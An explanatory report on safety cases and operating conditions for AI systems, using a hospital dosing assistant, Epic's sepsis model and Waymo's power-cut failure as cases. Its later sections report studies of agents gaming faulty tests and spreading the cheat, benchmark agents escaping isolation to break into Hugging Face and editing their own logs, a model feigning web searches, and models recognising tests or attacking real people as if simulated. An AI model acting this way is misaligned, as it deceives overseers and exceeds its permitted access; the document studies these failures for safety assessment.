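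The argument connects the evidence to the claim. It is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are, and *sound* if the premises are also true. For dangerous orders, the argument is that one in 15,000 times 1.5 per cent is one in a million. This argument needs at least four premises.

| Premise | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposes a dangerous dose at most once in 15,000 times | 45,000 clean cases from the hospital's records | all the records are from the summer |
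| Pharmacists miss at most 1.5 per cent of dangerous proposals | planted errors | pharmacists check more carefully when they expect a test |
| The planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones | errors copied from earlier versions of the software | the new version makes subtler mistakes |
| The software refuses requests outside the conditions | attempts to use it for children and in intensive care | a ward changes its purpose but keeps its code |

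Most disagreements will be about the last column rather than the multiplication. A reviewer might well doubt, for example, that pharmacists behave normally during a test. Confidence also falls when premises are combined. If the hospital has 95 per cent confidence in each of the first two premises, it can have only about 90 per cent confidence that both are true.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard does not cover the assurance of a service in ongoing operation, which many AI products are. The hospital therefore has to add its own rules for keeping the case up to date. For example, it could reopen the case after one dangerous order and suspend the assistant after two within a year.

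### Simple software beside the AI

Some of the evidence can come from parts of the system that contain no AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with functions that keep equipment in a safe state. It addresses AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and safety functions without AI that control equipment run by AI. The report offers guidance and uses the risk-based definition of safety from IEC 61508 instead of the one in TS 5723.

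The last of these suits the hospital best. A few lines of ordinary software could block every dose above the maximum for the drug, whatever the assistant proposes. Engineers can check such a rule completely, which they can't do with the model. If the rule stops nine in ten of the assistant's dangerous proposals, the model can be allowed one dangerous proposal in 1,500 cases, and the vendor needs 4,500 clean cases rather than 45,000 to show that it stays within that limit.

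That saving is overstated if it assumes that pharmacists still miss only 1.5 per cent of errors. The rule removes the absurdly high doses, which pharmacists would have noticed anyway. The remaining errors are doses that look normal but are wrong for the patient, and pharmacists may miss far more than 1.5 per cent of those. The hospital would have to repeat its test with planted errors that get past the rule.

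ISO/IEC also sort uses of AI by how much they affect a safety function. The levels range from A1, where AI is part of the safety function and can make decisions automatically, to D, where AI is completely separate from it. The dosing assistant would probably belong at level C, which covers AI that affects a safety function only indirectly. A worse model would trigger the rule more often, but the assistant doesn't operate the rule.

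A second scale classifies the technology by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. Machine learning tends to rate poorly, for reasons ISO/IEC list among the problems of testing it: there may be no specification to test against, tests cover only part of what the system might do, its behaviour is hard to predict, and it can drift over time. A model that keeps learning after release gradually moves away from the behaviour the engineers tested. The hospital has avoided this by allowing only one fixed version.

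### Confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A vendor's engineers believe in their product and want to sell it. They look for evidence that supports the claim, interpret ambiguous results as supporting it, and may never run the test that would refute it.

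In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

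Defenders reply that the bias comes from the people, not the format. Without a safety case, the engineers would be just as optimistic, but their reasoning would be unwritten. Once the premises are written down, someone else can challenge them. Many practitioners now make this part of the method by requiring authors to list every doubt they can think of and answer each one with evidence. Leveson herself similarly advises engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

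The reply is convincing only if someone actually tries to find faults in the safety case. NIST suggests independent auditors, but independence isn't enough. The Nimrod safety case had an outside adviser, and according to Haddon-Cave that firm approved the work without checking it properly. Reviewers also need time, access to the raw data and the power to stop the deployment, and the hospital should choose them, not the vendor. The hospital can also test them as it tests its pharmacists, by putting a few deliberate mistakes into the draft safety case and counting how many they find.

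## When the system is used outside its defined conditions

The hospital's safety case covers only requests that meet the written conditions. If somebody uses the dosing assistant for a ten-year-old, the definition in TS 5723 doesn't apply, so a wrong dose would not refute the claim of safety, even though the child would be in danger.

### How large the gap can be

The total probability that a request leads to danger has two parts:

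P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + P(not C) × P(D | not C)

P(C) is the share of requests that meet the conditions, and P(not C) is the share that don't. A safety claim sets a limit only on P(D | C), the risk when the conditions are met.

Suppose the vendor had only written "adults only" in the manual instead of making the software check each patient's age. Suppose also that 4 per cent of requests concern children, and that 5 per cent of the doses proposed for them are dangerous. For adults, the vendor found no dangerous doses in 3,000 cases, which puts the upper bound on the rate of dangerous doses at one in 1,000.

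| | Requests a day | Share of proposals that are dangerous | Dangerous proposals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, inside the conditions | 1,920 | at most 1 in 1,000 | at most 1.9 |
| Children, outside the conditions | 80 | 1 in 20 | 4 |

Before any pharmacist's check, at least two-thirds of the dangerous proposals come from the 4 per cent of requests that are for children. If the vendor made the assistant ten times more accurate for adults, the total would fall only from 5.9 a day to 4.2. An age check that blocked 19 in 20 of the requests for children would reduce it to about 2.1, plus any errors doctors made in working out the blocked doses themselves.

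If pharmacists missed 1.5 per cent of the dangerous doses for children, as they do for adults, a dangerous order for a child would get through about every 17 days. The committee's limit is one every 500 days. Pharmacists who rarely see children's doses might well miss more.

The 5 per cent is an assumption. A real hospital would rarely have a good figure, because people rarely test a system thoroughly where it isn't meant to work. Without any evidence, the only safe assumption is that every request outside the conditions could end in danger. But the hospital can measure the share of requests that fall outside them, P(not C), so anyone who wants to know the total risk should ask for that figure as well as the test results.

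### How a system leaves its conditions

The dosing assistant could leave its conditions in several ways even if nobody meant to break a rule:

- **New users.** An agency pharmacist without the training borrows a colleague's login.
- **A changed population.** A neighbouring hospital closes, and its much frailer patients fill the general wards.
- **Changed surroundings.** The laboratory buys a new machine that gives slightly different results for kidney function.
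- **Gradual drift.** Over two years, doctors prescribe different drugs and order fewer blood tests.

A system can also change its own conditions of use, as when pharmacists come to trust the assistant and stop reading its proposals. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists similar causes of drift, including changes in how common a disease is, new treatment guidelines and new laboratory equipment.

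The frailer patients are the hardest case to notice, because each of them may meet every written condition by being an adult on a general ward with a weight recorded in kilograms. But the mix of patients has changed, so the old test results no longer apply to the ward.

A model can also depend on a coincidence that holds only where it was developed. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment with neural networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back for testing, but they relied partly on the left and right markers on the images. At new hospitals, where those markers no longer matched the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance. More test cases from the original source would not have revealed the fault. Testers have to look for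 patients among whom the coincidence should not hold, such as those on a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position, sick or healthy.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

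*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays.

The new hospital and a different definition of sepsis both contributed to the drop. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. In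 terms of a safety claim, Epic and the researchers differed on what the model had to detect as well as where they tested it.

Later studies found that the model's performance depends on the setting. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for more than 900,000 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external test results from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did slightly worse than guessing in at least one test.

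In 2022 Epic released a revised model that each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the original at all four. All four had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study can't show how well it works without adjustment.

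Even after adjustment, health systems needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first used the second's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Epic advises against relying on the revised model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases in Michigan. The accuracy figures don't apply to those patients.

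### Losing accuracy elsewhere in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. When they trained it in community hospitals and used it in academic ones, its AUROC for patients aged 65 or over fell by 0.05. They found no such shift in the opposite direction.

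Changes within one hospital could matter more. After one of the hospitals changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another heart test, the researchers detected no shift. A hospital would have had trouble predicting which of these changes would matter.

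Such losses seem to be common. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on patients outside the original data. More than two-thirds of the studies it covers had not made that comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another review, calls the deterioration "an expected consequence of dataset shift", meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

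### Robustness and resilience

NIST covers part of the gap under two other characteristics of trustworthy AI, *robustness* and *resilience*. It adapted both from ISO/IEC's TS 5723.

A robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". An earlier ISO/IEC vocabulary used "any" circumstances, a standard no real system could meet. NIST extends robustness to uses "not initially anticipated". It also says that a system in an unexpected setting should minimize potential harm to people, which is the closest the AI RMF comes to a rule for the ten-year-old.

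A resilient system withstands unexpected events or changes, or else loses its functions in an orderly way. TS 5723 says that it should "degrade gracefully" when necessary, and NIST changed this to "safely and gracefully". Adding "safely" is useful because a graceful decline might still be unsafe, for example if the assistant sped up on a busy morning by skipping the age check.

NIST warns that addressing the characteristics of trustworthy AI one at a time will not make a system trustworthy. A buyer should therefore read a claim of safety together with what the vendor says about robustness and resilience. A claim of safety covers only the defined conditions, so it does not cover use by children if those conditions specify adult users. The buyer also needs to know which circumstances the vendor tested, because the word "robust" does not specify them.

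Both terms are vaguer than the definition of safety, because "a variety" could mean two wards or 200. The hospital can fix this by asking for a specific claim, such as "if a record shows an age under 18 or no age, the assistant declines at least 999 times in 1,000." By the 3/n rule, the vendor could support this claim with 3,000 independent attempts if the assistant declined every one.

ISO/IEC 25010:2023, a standard on the quality of software products, has more specific headings. Its definition of safety closely resembles the one in TS 5723, including the defined conditions, but it treats safety as a matter of degree and divides it into five parts:

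| Part | What the product does | Example for the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | stays within safe limits when it meets a hazard | never proposes more than the maximum dose |
| Risk identification | recognises events that could expose people to unacceptable risk | notices that a patient's weight has doubled since yesterday |
| Fail safe | switches to a safe mode or returns to a safe condition after a failure | makes no proposal if the records system stops responding |
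| Hazard warning | warns people early enough for them to react | tells the pharmacist immediately that it has declined, and why |
| Safe integration | stays safe when combined with other components | rechecks the unit of weight after a change to the records system |

These parts are useful as a checklist for a purchase contract because each describes something testers can check. A vendor can do well on four of them and still fail the one that matters in an emergency, so the hospital should ask about each part separately.

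### Known and unknown situations

Carmakers have a standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that remain even when no component has failed. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard on a motorway. ISO (2022) groups situations according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the hospital, the four groups might contain these cases:

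| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | an adult with a complete record | a child, for whom the software declines to propose a dose |
| **Unknown** | an untested combination of drugs that causes no trouble | two software updates that convert the same weight twice |

*Automotive Industry Insights*, from the car-industry standards association ASAM, states that the developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

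Unknown hazards can occur inside the defined conditions as well as outside them. The stopped school buses in Austin were inside the conditions for Waymo's cars, so a developer that looks for hazards only outside those conditions would miss this one. Some hazards outside the conditions are already known. A ten-year-old is outside the assistant's conditions, for example, but it is common knowledge that children need different doses. Other hazards will appear only after release, and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a chapter on monitoring for them during operation.

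*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note that NIST released in April 2026, describes, as an example of trustworthy AI, systems that monitor industrial plants and are themselves "monitored for changes in the environment outside verified regions of validity". It also mentions systems that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors. These are examples for a future profile rather than requirements.

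A "verified region" can be smaller than the defined conditions. Adults under 45 kilograms meet the assistant's defined conditions, but a sample of 3,000 cases includes only about 30 of them, so the hospital should watch for an increase in these patients.

### Detecting the exit and handing over

When a system is used outside its defined conditions, the people who run it have to detect this, hand the task over or stop, record what happened, and revise the conditions. Software can detect some of these cases before they do damage, as the assistant's age check does, but it can't detect that a pharmacist has borrowed a login or that the population of a ward is changing.

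Detecting gradual changes requires statistics. Subasri and colleagues compared a model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, using a 14-day window that they moved forward one day at a time. This comparison doesn't require patient outcomes, so the hospital can get a warning before anyone has reviewed them. The choice of window can affect the result. The researchers found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but the short windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

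A warning of this kind shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. With the threshold that worked best in the Toronto study, a daily test would also raise three or four false alarms a year by chance. The hospital needs a named person with time to investigate, or staff will soon ignore the warnings.

When the assistant declines a request, a doctor has to work out the dose by hand and can also make mistakes. Suppose the age check catches 99 per cent of the 80 daily requests for children, and doctors make a dangerous error in one calculation out of 1,000. The requests that slip through would lead to a dangerous proposal about every 25 days, and the doctors would make a dangerous error about every 13 days. With a good age check, most of the remaining risk comes from the manual calculations, so the hospital should test those too.

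A fallback that can handle a few refusals may also fail if many arrive at once. If the laboratory's computers failed for a day, no patient would have a recent kidney test, and the assistant might decline all 2,000 requests. At ten minutes each, the staff would need about 333 hours, or nearly 42 full shifts, to handle them, and urgent requests for patients with sepsis would wait in the same queue as routine requests for vitamins.

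### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and some of the cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In uncertain cases, a car may send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the answer. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer than usual. Waymo suspended its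 service at about 5.55 p.m.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If employees can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to need help will wait six minutes. The stationary cars also make the traffic worse, which can lead to more requests.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the problem. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report on a later hearing, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. It also reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand.

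According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city received 42 reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

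Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city found at least four such incidents. The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The city also admits that the overall effect is hard to measure, since the power cut would have slowed emergency services even without driverless cars.

The delayed ambulance still shows that stopping can endanger people. Under TS 5723, a 40-minute delay counts as endangering the patient, whatever the outcome. Crash counts would not include the delay, just as they did not include the school bus incidents.

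Under ISO 21448, a car that can't finish a trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a state meant to reduce risk, such as being parked. This usually works for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping during an emergency may protect their passengers while blocking ambulances and fire engines. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not immediately clear the roads.

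Waiting a few seconds for confirmation is a sensible precaution, because a car that crosses a dark junction by mistake can kill someone. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But a procedure that suits a small fleet can fail for a large one even if no car or junction has changed. The checks relied on a person being free to answer promptly, and that condition was not met. The conditions for a fleet should therefore include how many cars may need help at the same time.

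Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, sees the power cut as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). ISO 21448 already covers remote assistance where it can lead to hazards, so a developer that follows the standard has to account for the remote staff when it assesses safety.

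### Recording the exit and revising the conditions

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also added a way to mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. If none of the 7,000 crossings caused a crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about one in 2,300 crossings. That is weak evidence for a large fleet, and a person confirmed some of those crossings.

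Outsiders can't judge such a revision without records. The city wants the number, duration and location of stops so it can plan for an earthquake or a larger power cut. Waymo disclosed its totals voluntarily but asked the regulator to keep the detailed data confidential. At the March 2026 hearing, its representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote employees the company had for each car. They also would not commit to building the fire department's "avoid the area" notices into the software, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

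Waymo told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making needed to address. The city disagrees and wants companies to write emergency plans, consult local agencies and test the plans in joint exercises. The city has the better argument, because its dispatchers and ambulance crews bear much of the risk when a company's fallback fails.

For the dosing assistant, the hospital should record every refusal, its cause and how long the patient then waited. It should also review a random sample of accepted requests to find uses outside the defined conditions that the software missed. The hospital can then estimate P(not C) and see which conditions staff break most often.

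The committee can then block a use more firmly, provide more staff for the fallback, or widen the conditions after new tests. It should not widen them just because nothing has gone wrong so far. If a doctor has used the assistant for ten children without trouble, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous doses is still about one in four.

Retraining the model is another option. In the Toronto study, updating the model whenever the statistics showed a shift worked better during the pandemic than updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it unchanged. But Subasri and colleagues warn that a retrained model can lose what it learned earlier or fit recent patients too closely. The hospital would also need new evidence for the retrained model.

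The hospital could rehearse a failure by switching the assistant off for an hour on a quiet afternoon. About 83 requests would normally arrive in that time. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly 14 hours of work, so the staff would have to decide which patients can wait. The committee could then keep printed dose tables on every ward and write into the conditions how many refusals an hour the pharmacists can handle.

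## Capabilities and behaviour that nobody specified

The patients, staff and records can all stay exactly as the hospital's list describes them while the dosing assistant turns out to do something new. This can happen in four ways:

- Someone finds a capability late, in a model that hasn't changed. After a year, a doctor discovers that the assistant will answer a question typed into the field for the drug's name, and colleagues start using it to choose drugs.
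- Someone adds a capability through tools, further training or better prompts. For example, the vendor lets the assistant order blood tests so that it declines fewer requests.
- Behaviour appears only when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) work side by side. The hospital might give every ward its own copy of the assistant, with a shared log of approved doses.
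- The system behaves differently in tests and in use. The model might be more cautious with records that look like test material.

If a system turns out to have always had a capability that endangers a patient under the written conditions, the claim that it was safe was false from the start. Adding a capability later, however, creates a new system that the original claim did not cover.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has found a capability or added it. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and then adjust it in a second stage called post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training often brings out abilities the model already had, so models built with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely. A better prompt can sometimes bring out such abilities without further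 training.

A test therefore shows only what the testers got the model to do. Suppose they try 300 times to make the assistant propose a dose for a child, and fail every time. By the 3/n rule, up to one attempt in 100 could still succeed. If 50 doctors each try once a week, that rate would give 26 successes a year. The real number could be higher, because a doctor who finds a working trick will probably tell the others.

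### How well capabilities can be forecast

If developers could predict what a model will be able to do, they could write the conditions in advance. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their definition, which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers.

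Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove some but not all of the jumps. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

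Whether abilities appear suddenly or improve gradually matters less for a safety claim than it might seem. A patient needs the whole dose to be right, and gradual improvement in partly correct answers helps only if someone was already measuring it. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers also use "emergent" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. Such an ability can improve gradually and still surprise the model's developers.

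Forecasts have improved for abilities that researchers know to look for. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) projected models' accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computing power with about half the error of other methods. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when small open models would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in a text by tracking an internal component that forms before the ability appears. All three of its preregistered predictions held in both model families.

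However, the amount of warning varied a lot. In one family, the component was present after 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training and the ability by 12 billion. In the other, the component was present after 1 billion and the ability by 21 billion. The researchers also knew which component to watch, but nobody knows this for an ability that no one has thought of.

Forecasts are much weaker without that kind of knowledge. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), frontier models predicted the course of training runs no better overall than a forecast that the latest score would stay the same. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more context about the run increased its error by 27 per cent. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026), Claude estimated how well AI systems would do on eight benchmarks released after its training data ended. Without sample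 questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did.

Developers can also try to forecast how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its rate estimates were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates.

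The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Nobody had specified this behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that their method would have revealed it before release. But for GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the hospital's rate were underestimated by the same factor, it would see a dangerous order every 24 days instead of every 500.

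Rare failures are even harder to find. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Old conversations may also never prompt a new model to use an ability that its predecessor lacked.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see each other's work. *Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work.

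Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

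The results for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, depended heavily on what the agent could see:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| no team or record | 7% |
| an empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| a record with only honest work | 4% |
| a record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33 per cent to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

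Catching the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent if it marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

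Vaid tested agents only on programming problems that each had a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents ran on the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

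The finding still matters for anyone who tests a single agent and then deploys a team. Suppose the hospital's copies of the assistant share a log, and 100 requests a day lack a recent kidney test. An honest copy declines these requests, but a copy could cheat by filling in a plausible number to get the record past the completeness check. If the copies cheated as often as Vaid's lone agents, they would invent seven kidney results a day, but with an accepted cheat in the log they would invent 94.

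Errors that spread in this way also violate the 3/n rule's assumption of independence. The hospital's conditions should therefore limit both the number of copies and their access to each other's work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

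METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored their work, rather than to steal the answers.

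Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

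OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests, and the main model involved was an internal one that it did not intend to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often OpenAI's public products would do something similar. It is much stronger evidence that written conditions can stop holding, because OpenAI meant to judge the models with no internet access and one agent per task, and the agents' own actions ended both conditions.

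In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and getting online, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. An alert on 27 June also led staff to the messages, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The incident exposes a gap in the definition of safety. Read literally, the definition doesn't count a system as unsafe for anything it does after breaking out of its stated conditions. If OpenAI had claimed that the models were safe "when isolated from the internet and from each other", the claim would have stopped applying as soon as the agents broke the isolation, and nothing they did to Hugging Face could have refuted it.

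The solution is to treat any condition that the system can change as part of the claim. The developer then has to show that the system doesn't break the condition, as well as that it is safe while the condition holds. For a single run that starts within the conditions, the limit becomes:

P(the system breaks a condition) + P(danger while the conditions hold) ≤ t

This counts every such break as a failure, even if nobody is endangered. That is strict, but reasonable when nobody has tested what the system does next. If the vendor lets the dosing assistant edit records, it could change a patient's recorded age, and the software's age check would no longer protect children.

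The agents also altered some of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined. METR found only small-scale changes but could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. The hospital should keep its logs where the assistant can't write to them. Otherwise, a safety case could rest on records that the assistant had edited.

### When a model can recognise a test

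Even a securely isolated test with accurate logs may not predict behaviour in use, because a model can often recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best in its family. An older model's failure to recognise tests therefore doesn't show that a newer one will also fail.

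Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It seems to have recognised the tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions.

A model that recognises a test when asked doesn't necessarily act differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicated the effect in 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, notes that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

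The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. But awareness didn't systematically affect the outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified the setting as a simulated test and concluded that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a substance, which it then did.

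A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, while stating that the people were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, but Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did.

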